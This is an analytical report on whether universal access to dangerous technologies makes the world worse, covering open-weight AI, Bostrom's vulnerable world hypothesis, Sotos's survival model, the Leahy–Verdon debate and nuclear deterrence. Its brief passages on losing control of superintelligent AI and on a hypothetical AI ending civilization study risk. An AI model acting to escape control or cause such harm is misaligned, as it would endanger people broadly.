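# Judging whether universal access to a dangerous technology would make the world worse: deduction, evidence and expert judgement

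## The claim and the three ways of supporting it

Access to a technology is universal when practically anyone who wants to use it can. Bicycles, matches and spreadsheets have been this accessible for a long time without objection, but people do object to universal access to a few technologies. Governments limit who may hold plutonium or buy military explosives, and in recent years a similar dispute has arisen over open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine what the model does) anyone can download, run and modify.

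People in these disputes often claim that a world in which everyone can use the dangerous technology must be worse than one in which only a few people or nobody can. This is plainly true of some imaginable technologies. If a cheap device could kill everyone on Earth at the press of a button, somebody would press it before many people owned one. The claim is much harder to judge for real technologies, and people support it in different ways. Some deduce it from what the technology could do, some point to what happened with earlier technologies, and others cite specialists who believe it.

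### A comparison of two worlds

The claim compares the universal-access world with a baseline world over some period, counting everything that matters in each. If W(U) is how good the universal-access world is and W(B) is how good the baseline world is, the claim is that W(U) < W(B).

The claim that universal access would make the world worse is much stronger than the claim that it would do harm. Universal access to kitchen knives does harm, but hardly anyone thinks the world would be better without them. Judging the stronger claim requires counting the benefits of universal access as well as the harms that would occur without it, which people tend to forget.

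Universal access can be compared with at least four baselines: a world without the technology, a world in which only approved users have it, a world in which one government or company has a monopoly on it, and the world with today's level of access. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Take a program that finds exploitable flaws in other software. Criminals can use it to break into computers, and the people who maintain the software can use it to repair the same flaws first. The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, and only illustrate the arithmetic.

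| World | Benefits | Harms | Balance | Universal access, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the program | 0 | 0 | 0 | better by 20 |
| Only vetted maintainers have it | 70 | 10 | 60 | worse by 40 |
| One government has it and spies on everyone else | 20 | 50 | −30 | better by 50 |
| Today: a weaker version already circulates | 60 | 45 | 15 | better by 5 |
| Universal access | 100 | 80 | 20 | |

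Universal access does more harm than any other arrangement in the table, yet it still comes out better than three of the four baselines. Other figures would give other verdicts, but nobody can check the claim that universal access would make the world worse until someone names the baseline. Measured from today's access, release adds 35 units of harm rather than 80, which is why people who argue about releasing a technology talk about marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what is already available.

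Some baselines are hard even to describe. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasted AI with asteroids and climate change. One can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and project emissions assuming nobody has a reason to cut them. The reader saw no such clean starting point for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable just to have a product worth selling. AI might therefore never be built without some safety work.

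### What must be fixed before anyone can judge

Besides the baseline, four things need fixing: the technology, the access, the harm and the period.

"Nuclear technology" includes hospital isotopes, power stations and bombs, and someone could reasonably want everyone to benefit from one of these and nobody to have access to another. "AI" is at least as broad a term, so an argument about a system that could design weapons does not carry over to one that drafts letters.

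Access can also mean different things. Someone who downloads the complete drawings of a fighter jet still has no factory, engine alloys or pilot. Publishing the drawings gives everyone access to them, but whether it brings universal access to fighter jets any closer depends on how much of the difficulty lay in the design. Legal permission is different again, since a law may allow something almost nobody can afford or forbid something anyone can do at home. In this report, universal access means that the people who want to use the technology can actually use it.

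The harm could be deaths per year, money stolen, lost political freedom or the end of civilization, and one kind of harm can fall while another rises. A technology might reduce ordinary deaths every year but add a small tail risk, meaning a risk of a very rare and very harmful event. Someone who counts average yearly deaths and someone who cares mainly about survival could agree on every fact about such a technology and still disagree about which of the two worlds is worse.

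As for the period, suppose that universal access brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% for one year, about 63% for a century and more than 99.99% for a thousand years. A person thinking about the next decade and a person thinking about the long future may sound as though they disagree about the danger when they only disagree about *n*. (The benefits pile up over the years as well, at least until the catastrophe.)

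### Deduction, induction and expert judgement

The word "must" in the claim matters. To show that universal access *must* make the world worse, one needs a deductive argument, an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. An argument with that property is valid. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The difference is easy to see in an example:

1. If a technology lets any single user destroy civilization, universal access to it is worse than having no such technology.
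2. This technology lets any single user destroy civilization.
3. Therefore universal access to this technology is worse than having no such technology.

The argument is valid whatever "this technology" refers to. If it refers to bicycles, the argument is still valid but absurd, because premise 2 is false. We can check validity by reasoning alone, since it depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Checking soundness also requires finding out what the technology does.

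Finding out usually involves induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The observed cases form a reference class, from which one estimates how often a new kind of event will happen. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. Using a different dataset might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can accept.

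The less an event resembles past ones, the harder it is to choose a reference class for it. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who discusses a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015. One could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class gives its own frequency. Human extinction caused by AI has even less precedent. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these gives any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They call the difference between this case and more familiar ones a matter of degree, since no event has one correct reference class.

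Their essay sorts risk estimates into inductive, deductive and subjective ones, and says these are the only known ways for a forecaster to try to convince a sceptic. An inductive estimate comes from a reference class. A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the thing works. In a story they borrow from Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be that exact because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts, and he doesn't know only which bust it is in. This is deduction in the same sense as before, with a probability as its conclusion. If his model is right, the chance is two-thirds, so any doubt about that figure has to be about the model.

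They think this works for only one extinction risk, asteroid impacts. It works there because the system is purely physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate the frequency of larger impacts that nobody has seen. Researchers can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to calculate the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The frequency curve comes from induction, and deduction is used to extend it beyond the observed impacts. There is no comparable curve for what companies will invent or how governments will respond.

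The third way is to rely on expert judgement. A specialist or trained forecaster gives a subjective estimate, a number offered on their own authority rather than read directly off data or a model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this method can't serve as a fallback when the other two can't be used. Suppose a specialist puts the risk at 10% and someone asks why. She may point to similar cases, which makes the estimate inductive, or describe a mechanism, which makes it deductive. She may be unable to say, since people often can't put their reasoning into words, but the number is a guess unless her reasoning draws on cases or mechanisms. The subjective method only spares the forecaster from having to explain the estimate. A forecaster can offer a good track record in place of an explanation, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting ordinary events carries over to unprecedented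 ones.

They think the explanation matters most when a government wants to act. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence, and they see no reason to ask for less with other forecasts. One of their examples is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which hurts people who would have benefited from them. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, though companies and individuals may use whatever forecasts they like.

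I would not be fair to leave the essay there, because one of its readers raised a good objection.

The reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can consider forecasts about AI so unreliable and also say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast. They promise an argument for this claim in a later essay, and in a note they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle about who has to produce evidence, but it doesn't show which world is worse.

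Their pessimism about induction also applies to an extreme case, extinction. Many claims about universal access concern injuries, crimes or wars, and people have held firearms and explosives for generations, so there is past evidence to consult.

### The debate between Leahy and Verdon

A public debate between Connor Leahy and Guillaume Verdon in February 2024 shows how the kinds of support get mixed together. According to the podcast Modern CTO, Leahy co-founded the AI research group EleutherAI, ran the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI. Verdon is a physicist who founded the computing hardware company Extropic and, under the name Beff Jezos, started a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The interview podcast episode *Guillaume Verdon* describes the movement as holding that rapid technological progress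 is the ethically best course for humanity.

The three-hour recording, MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), opens with a quarter of an hour on whether to ban any technology at all, according to its published chapter times. One listener's running notes say that Verdon eventually agreed that some technologies might deserve a ban. Leahy then went through a series of thought experiments. He asked what would follow if somebody found a way to collapse the vacuum, a speculative physical process that would destroy everything it reached. He also asked whether anyone should publish the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet, or an AI that could design one.

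Late in the debate, by the same listener's account, Leahy compared technological progress to rolling a die repeatedly with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, so that eventually a roll is fatal. This conclusion follows if the rolling never ends and the chance of a fatal roll never drops below some fixed level, but not if people make the rolls safer quickly enough. If the risk is 1% on the first roll and halves on every later one, the total risk is no more than 2%, however many rolls follow. The listener objected that nobody had proposed rolling forever regardless of what happened. According to the listener's notes, Verdon was willing to improve institutions and policy but thought it far too early to act on AI. Leahy asked how anyone would know when it was time.

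Leahy later explained on X that he used the thought experiments to establish a conditional first, that if AI of human-level generality were dangerous, nobody should release it openly. Some people he had debated rejected even that, and it is pointless to argue with them about how dangerous AI is, since the answer would not change their minds. Settling the conditional before asking whether AI is in fact dangerous is a sensible way to run an argument, and it matches the distinction between validity and soundness almost exactly. The thought experiments therefore could not show that AI is dangerous.

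Listeners disagreed about whether Leahy had ever got to that part. They used Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which humanity draws inventions from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. The listener who took the notes complained that Leahy had assumed AI to be a black ball and then argued for the easy part, that one shouldn't draw black balls. A defender replied that Leahy was talking about powerful technology in general, and quoted passages from a machine transcript in which Leahy calls AI only the most salient current example and says that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons.

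The defender is probably right about what Leahy meant, but the complaint still holds. An argument about technology in general applies to AI only if AI is the dangerous kind and will become dangerous too fast for people to stop it later. Verdon also needed to show that there will be enough warning to act in time, and saying it is "too early" doesn't show that.

The note-taker compared worrying about superintelligent AI now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The defender replied that nobody would ignore a comet with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years until the last moment. Each analogy has the disputed premise built in. The comet is persuasive because astronomers could calculate the 10%, but the two sides disagree about what that number is for AI. A third listener argued by induction that technology has done more good than harm since the industrial revolution and that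 no black ball has turned up, so anyone who wants action should first prove that one exists.

The two debaters also seem to have had different baselines in mind, so they could have disagreed about universal access even if they agreed on exactly how dangerous AI is. MLST describes Verdon as emphasizing growth and adaptability and warning against too much legislation and centralized control. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) discusses decentralization with him under the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American constitutional right to bear arms. Someone who worries about centralized control is likely to compare universal access with a monopoly. Leahy, in the quoted transcript, did not trust existing institutions with extremely powerful technology either, which puts his baseline closer to a world where nobody has it yet.

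## Building the deductive argument

The black ball that divided the debate's listeners comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument that easy mass destruction would ruin civilization. Bostrom states most of his premises openly, so the argument is fairly easy to break into steps. He starts with a hypothetical bomb that nobody can build in reality.

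### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". This annoyed him so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

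Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But he couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret further. Even if he and Einstein had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered what was so dangerous. Some would have worked it out and told their friends, and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. After the first few nuclear explosions, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but people would still have been able to find pieces of glass for a long time.

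In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are gone, nobody uses electricity or glass, and people who keep forbidden materials may be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

The story is fiction, but nobody in 1933 could have ruled it out. In *Differential Technology Development*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Sandberg sees no reason in principle why someone couldn't have started a chain reaction by using household ingredients in a clever way. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs only around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Few have obtained nuclear bombs because the material is so hard to make, and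 physicists could only learn that by studying nature.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn of inventions contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the condition the world is in now, and it has three features:

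- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Every state tries to prevent murder, and murders still happen.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all when countries think their vital security is at stake.
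- Diverse motivations. People and states act from a wide range of recognizably human motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza.

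Easy nukes are what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely in the default condition. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape. If the same five people could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years. He notes that the sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

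Bostrom argues that easy nukes could end civilization without anyone planning it, because hundreds of people who have never met could each destroy one city out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. A single bomb can't end civilization, and someone planning to destroy hundreds of cities would find it very hard to place all the bombs without getting caught.

He says this "almost follows from the law of large numbers" if a randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to do it. The chance that at least one person acts grows with the number of people, just as a yearly risk of catastrophe adds up over time. If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is about 0.1% for a thousand people, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. The calculation is correct, but the result depends on the one-in-a-million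 figure and on the assumption that people act independently, which is open to objection.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is in the part of the residual that no threat of punishment would deter, but he gives no survey or crime statistics for this. One in a million would be 8,000 people in today's world, and each would have to kill 150,000 people on average to reach his threshold of 15% of the world's population. If the share were one in ten million, there would be 800 such people, and each would have to kill 1.5 million on average. Easily made hydrogen bombs might still kill that many, but a less powerful weapon would not.

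### The argument in numbered premises

Bostrom's reasoning can serve as an argument against universal access to a particular technology if someone writes out all the steps:

1. Under universal access, practically anyone who wants to use the technology can.
2. One person or a small group can use it to destroy a city or more.
3. Enough people would try this to devastate civilization if their attempts succeeded.
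4. Too few attempts would fail, and defenders would stop too few of the rest, to prevent the devastation.
5. Therefore universal access would devastate civilization.
6. The baseline world would escape devastation.
7. Whatever good universal access adds to the baseline would not outweigh the devastation.
8. Therefore universal access would make the world worse than the baseline.

The argument is valid, and the default condition supports two of its premises. People's diverse motivations support the premise that enough of them would try (3), and the limits on policing and global governance support the premise that enough would get through (4). Governance matters because one country that refuses to watch its citizens can be a base for an attack on all the others.

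Line 5 establishes only an enormous harm, though people often stop there. The verdict also needs the premises about the baseline (6) and the benefits (7). Bostrom doesn't need to state either premise because he isn't comparing universal access with a baseline. But he had a related comparison in mind when he chose his threshold of devastation, since he wanted a disaster bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or a world government.

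The premise about the baseline (6) can be false even when few people have the technology. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which the side that launched its missiles first would come through almost unharmed. Each superpower would have had a strong reason to attack before the other did, so civilization could have been devastated even if only two governments had access. Someone who prefers restricted access therefore has to show that the people who keep it won't cause a disaster themselves.

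Premise (7) concerns the technology's benefits. In an endnote, Bostrom describes a "bleeding world", which is already losing value quickly, for instance because people keep dying of old age. Someone who sees our world this way might accept considerable danger to get a technology that stopped the losses. With easy nukes, hardly anyone would defend the premise at length, because easily made explosions clearly wouldn't make up for the loss of most large cities. The premise probably goes unstated so often because it is so obvious in this example, which is the one everyone remembers.

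The numbered argument also has "would" where Bostrom has "extremely likely". With probabilities in the premises, only a comparison of averages follows. Let *q* be the amount by which universal access raises the probability of devastation over the chosen period, *D* the loss if devastation happens, and *G* the good that universal access adds to the baseline. Universal access is worse on average when

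*q* × *D* > *G*

If *q* is 0.9, the added good has to be worth nine-tenths of everything devastation would destroy. If *q* is 0.0001, it has to be worth only one ten-thousandth of that, and a useful technology might well manage it. (People who think survival matters more than an average can express would ask for a larger *G*.)

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion holds only while the default condition lasts. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones and officers intercept anyone who starts to prepare an attack. If that worked, the premise that enough attackers would get through would no longer be true, and universal access might be survivable. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also says it could entrench a despotic regime, and he reaches no overall verdict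 on building it.

He also calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. His position is easy to misreport because the paper contains so much about what to do if the hypothesis is true.

Getting from "a black ball is possible" to "we will draw one" also requires something like Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg discusses. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless research and development effectively stop. Sandberg concedes that this can't be true of every possible machine, because there are far too many to build. But he has reviewed a long list of attempted bans, from margarine to blinding lasers, and found none that worked completely. Bans work best when a technology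 needs large, expensive and visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, and tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight.

Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the default condition persists. He thinks asking which kind of world we live in is valuable even without an answer. To show how little a world's inhabitants might suspect the danger, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts fires out. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium catches fire and burns hot enough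 to pull more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the planet.

Nielsen adds that physics alone doesn't determine whether such recipes exist. Whether a given molecule can start a pandemic, for example, depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it. So the premises about what a technology can do (2) and how often attacks succeed (4) can hold in one decade but not another.

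The hypothesis could be true even if universal access to cheap DNA synthesis is harmless, because the black ball could be some other technology. Universal access to DNA synthesis could also make the world worse even if the hypothesis is false, since a technology can do more harm than good while killing far fewer than 1.2 billion people.

### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, expressed the danger of widespread destructive ability as a formula. He was interested in how long a civilization that sends out signals lasts, which is one term in Drake's equation for estimating the number of such civilizations in the galaxy. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), he supposes that biotechnology could let thousands or millions of individuals end a civilization, and asks how long it would then survive.

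The model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people able to end civilization, and *P* is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. One person refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. If they all decide independently, all *E* of them refrain for a year with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and for *y* years with probability

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

The median lifetime is the number of years after which this probability falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives *y* = ln 0.5 / (*E* ln(1 − *P*)). For small *P*, ln(1 − *P*) is approximately −*P*, so the median is about 0.693/(*EP*).

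Suppose that 8 million people, one in a thousand of those now alive, can end civilization, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing it in any year. The product *EP* is 0.008, so civilization's median lifetime is 0.693/0.008, or about 87 years. These people would be extremely peaceful by ordinary standards, since one of them acting alone would take a billion years on average to end civilization. The median depends only on the product, so a smaller group of 8,000 more dangerous people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, would also give about 87 years.

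Sotos calculates that if a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization, its median survival is about 700 years. He also used PubMed, a database of medical publications, to estimate how many people have the relevant skills. Based on that estimate, the 2019 version of *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* puts the median survival of human civilization at decades to centuries.

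Sotos (2021) returned to the model two years later, in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, with a much larger *P*. He sets it at one in a million per capable person per year and says even that is probably too low.

| People able to end civilization | Number | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biologists who know how, a small group | 3,000 | 231 years |
| Molecular biologists who know how, a larger group | 30,000 | 23 years |
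| Authors of five or more articles on genetic techniques, 2008–2015 | 180,000 | 3.8 years |
| People and families with at least $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| The same billionaires, if one of them has a 15% chance a year | 2,755 | 4.2 years |

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are mostly guesses. Writing five articles on genetic techniques is weak evidence that someone could end civilization. Sotos grants that an attacker might need money for staff and equipment as well as knowledge, so he counts billionaires instead. He doesn't know how much the project would cost. At $10 billion, only 228 people and families could have paid when he wrote, and the same formula gives a median of about 3,000 years. At $50 billion, about two dozen could have paid, and the median is nearly 29,000 years. The median depends just as much on *P*. If each of the 180,000 authors has the one-in-a-billion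 chance from his earlier example, the median for that group rises from 3.8 years to about 3,900.

Real people aren't equally dangerous, and an appendix to the 2021 essay extends the model to unequal probabilities. The chance that everyone refrains is a product with one factor for each person. Taking the logarithm turns this into a sum, which for small probabilities is approximately minus the total of everyone's *P*. The median lifetime is therefore about 0.693 divided by that total. A person with *k* times the normal *P* counts as *k* normal people, so three people each six times as dangerous as normal count as eighteen.

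This shortcut works as long as nobody's *P* is above about 0.1. For the billionaire with a 15% chance, slightly above that limit, the shortcut gives 4.5 years instead of the exact 4.2. A single person with *P* = 1 ends civilization within the year, however peaceful everybody else is. Sotos applies the same method to a hypothetical superintelligent machine with a 5% chance a year of ending civilization, which he counts as 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance a year.

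If a handful of people account for most of the total harm, an estimate of the danger should focus on them, because learning more about the average person hardly improves it.

The model assumes that *E* and *P* stay constant, that people act independently, and that the first person to act ends civilization. If *E* grows as the technology spreads, civilization has less time than the formula gives for today's *E*. Others have objected to these assumptions, especially independence. A more practical problem is that no single study could measure *P*, which combines a person's wish to end civilization, their ability to do it, and the failure of everyone who might stop them.

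### Splitting the risk into four factors

The risk is easier to check after splitting it into parts:

expected catastrophes a year = *N* × *i* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

*N* is the number of people with access. *i* is the share of them who try to cause a catastrophe in a given year. *s* is the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered, and *d* is the chance that defences stop an attempt that would otherwise have worked. Defences here range from police informants to vaccines.

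Suppose that 5 billion people have access, that one in 10 million of them makes an attempt each year, and that 1% of attempts would work. None of these figures is an estimate for a real technology. There would be 500 attempts a year, and 5 would work unless defences stopped them.

| | Defences stop 90% | Defences stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 500 | 500 |
| Attempts a year that would work if nobody interfered | 5 | 5 |
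| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years | 99% | 5% |

The last row comes from the formula 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the expected number of catastrophes a year and *t* the number of years. Over ten years the expected number is 5 in one column and 0.05 in the other.

Defences that stop 90% of attacks and defences that stop 99.9% may both sound good, but the weaker ones let through a hundred times as many. The same people with the same weapon and the same intentions produce near-certain catastrophe in one column and a fairly small risk in the other. (It is still a large risk by the standards of, say, aviation.)

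If each catastrophe ends civilization, this is Sotos's model with *E* equal to *N* and *P* equal to *i* × *s* × (1 − *d*). Civilization's median lifetime is then about 1.4 years with the weaker defences and 139 years with the stronger ones. If each catastrophe destroys one city, civilization continues and the number of catastrophes keeps rising, so anyone using the formula has to say which kind of event they are counting.

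The claim about universal access compares two worlds, so the formula must be applied to each. Suppose that in the baseline only 50,000 vetted people have the technology, and that defences are the weaker ones. If the vetted users were just like everyone else, the rate would fall by a factor of 100,000, from 0.5 a year to 0.000005. But vetted users are likely to be experts. If half of their attempts would work instead of 1%, the baseline rate is 0.00025 a year, and restricting access cuts the risk by a factor of 2,000. Vetting might also lower *i*, and universal access might raise *d* by giving defenders better tools, so it would be a mistake to change only *N*.

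The last step is to weigh the benefits against the catastrophes. Suppose each catastrophe kills a million people, and universal access saves 100,000 lives a year compared with a baseline in which nobody has the technology. With the weaker defences, catastrophes kill an average of 500,000 people a year, so universal access is worse than the baseline by 400,000 lives a year. With the stronger defences, they kill an average of 5,000, so it is better by 95,000. Universal access can therefore add catastrophes without making the world worse, measured by lives.

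Halving any of the four quantities *N*, *i*, *s* or 1 − *d* halves the expected number of catastrophes, but it may reduce the chance of having at least one by much less. Halving the number of attackers cuts the ten-year chance from about 5% to 2.5% with the stronger defences, but only from 99% to 92% with the weaker ones, because enough attacks would still get through to make a catastrophe likely. Similarly, Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. Devastating civilization might take one attacker or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed lies between the residual's new size and its old one. That gap covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude,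 which is 10% of the range if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude and 5% if it spans six.

In the most extreme case, the cheap device that kills everyone at the press of a button, one can reach a verdict with almost no data. Every attempt works and no defence exists, so *s* is 1 and *d* is 0. With 5 billion owners and one in 10 million trying each year, there would be 500 attempts in the first year, and one is enough. Even if this estimate of *i* were a thousand times too high, there would still be an attempt every two years on average, and a 99% chance of extinction within ten years. The device's benefits wouldn't change the verdict, since nobody would be left to enjoy them. The verdict would change only if practically nobody on Earth would ever press the button.

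Few real technologies are like that. To apply the argument to the others, we need to find out how many people could really use the technology, how many of them would try to do harm, how often they would succeed, and how much defenders would stop, both with universal access and in the baseline. We also need to know how bad one catastrophe would be and how much good the technology would do in each case.

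The formula can also be used to calculate how effective defences would need to be. If the first three figures in the illustration were right and a government wanted to keep the chance of any catastrophe in a century below 1%, its defences would have to stop about 99.998% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Someone who believes universal access would be that safe has to believe either that defenders could do this or that one of the first three figures is much too high.

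## Checking the deduction for rival arguments and hidden errors

Anyone convinced by a numbered argument should try writing one for the opposite conclusion. With nuclear weapons it takes six lines:

1. If every state had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, any state that attacked another would expect to lose more than it could gain.
2. States don't start wars in which they expect to lose more than they could gain.
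3. Therefore these states would not go to war with each other.
4. In the baseline world, where few states have such weapons, states would fight large wars.
5. Nothing else that changed would do as much harm as those wars.
6. Therefore the world would be better if every state had such weapons.

This argument is as valid as the one against easy nukes. When two valid arguments reach contradictory conclusions about the same technology, users and baseline, at least one has a false premise. Here the users differ, so both could be sound, since deterrence might work on states but not on individuals.

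### Deterrence between states

The best-known case for nuclear proliferation is *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981). Waltz complained that people who feared proliferation listed dangers they could imagine without showing how likely those dangers were. He proposed to deduce what states would do from the structure of international politics, and to infer the rest from past events.

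Waltz's deduction starts from the fact that no authority stands above states, so each has to provide for its own security. A state can dissuade an attacker by making the attack too difficult (defence) or the punishment too severe (deterrence). Nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike make deterrence easier. A state that has them doesn't need to conquer its neighbours' territory as a buffer, and an attacker can hope for small gains at most, because large ones would invite retaliation. Waltz contrasts Britain and France, which blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory, with Kennedy and Khrushchev, who were extremely careful during the Cuban missile crisis. He also thinks that states misjudge each other less when they rely on missiles, because a better missile doesn't stop the other side's missiles from arriving, whereas a better battleship made older ones obsolete in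 1906.

He bases the induction on 35 years without a general war among the major powers. He finds it odd to expect future nuclear states to do what current ones have not done.

Waltz was not arguing for universal access. He counted seven nuclear states, expected ten, twelve or eighteen someday, and called the slow spread fortunate because rapid changes can be unsettling.

Scott Sagan is Waltz's main opponent. In *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter based on his 1994 article, he points out that the rationality of states is an assumption nobody has established by testing. He lists three things stable deterrence requires: no state attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons, both sides' weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz expects states to meet these requirements because doing so is in their interest. Sagan replies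 that the military organizations handling the weapons follow routines, pursue their own interests and often lose sight of the overall goal.

Waltz and Sagan disagree sharply about preventive war. Waltz thinks a state would rarely attack a rival's unfinished programme, since the rival could start again, and wouldn't dare attack once there was any chance of nuclear retaliation. Sagan expects military officers to find such a war much more attractive than civilians do, because officers prefer offensive plans, focus on defeating the enemy, and leave the war's aftermath to politicians. He looks for these problems first in the United States, where civilian control of the military is strong, because if they occur there, they are probably worse in states whose armies run the government.

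Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* summarizes Sagan's argument about India and Pakistan: organizations control the weapons, so one can't predict what will happen from the interests of statesmen alone. This argument doesn't assume that any leader is mad or stupid. Sagan and Waltz therefore disagree about whether states avoid wars they expect to leave them worse off (2), and about whether new nuclear states will build weapons that can survive an attack (1).

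The blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), on Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is true if the question is whether nuclear states will *never* fight, or if one failure would end civilization. If the question is which world is worse, a single limited nuclear war would also have to do more harm than all the wars that deterrence had prevented. (Statistical studies of nuclear weapons and conflict bear on this.)

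The risk of deterrence failing also depends on the number of nuclear states. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, doubts that lessons from the Cold War carry over to several regional nuclear rivalries at once. Two states form one pair, nine form 36 and eighteen form 153. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of deterrence failing each year, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be 0.1% with two states, 3.5% with nine and 14% with eighteen. These figures are too pessimistic as a forecast because most pairs of states have no quarrel, but they show why stability between two nuclear states is weak evidence that there would be stability among many.

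### When everyone has a veto

In 1957 the political scientist Morton Kaplan described a hypothetical order in which every actor could destroy every other, and called it the unit veto system. An actor in this system can't prevent its own destruction, but it can destroy whoever attacks it. It doesn't need allies, because its own threat protects it. The standoff lasts as long as every actor resists blackmail and would retaliate if attacked.

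If deterrence worked for individuals as well as states, it would be the strongest argument for giving everyone access to a weapon, because nobody could rob, enslave or invade even the weakest. Supporters of restricted access would then have to explain why the weak should be left unable to defend themselves against the strong.

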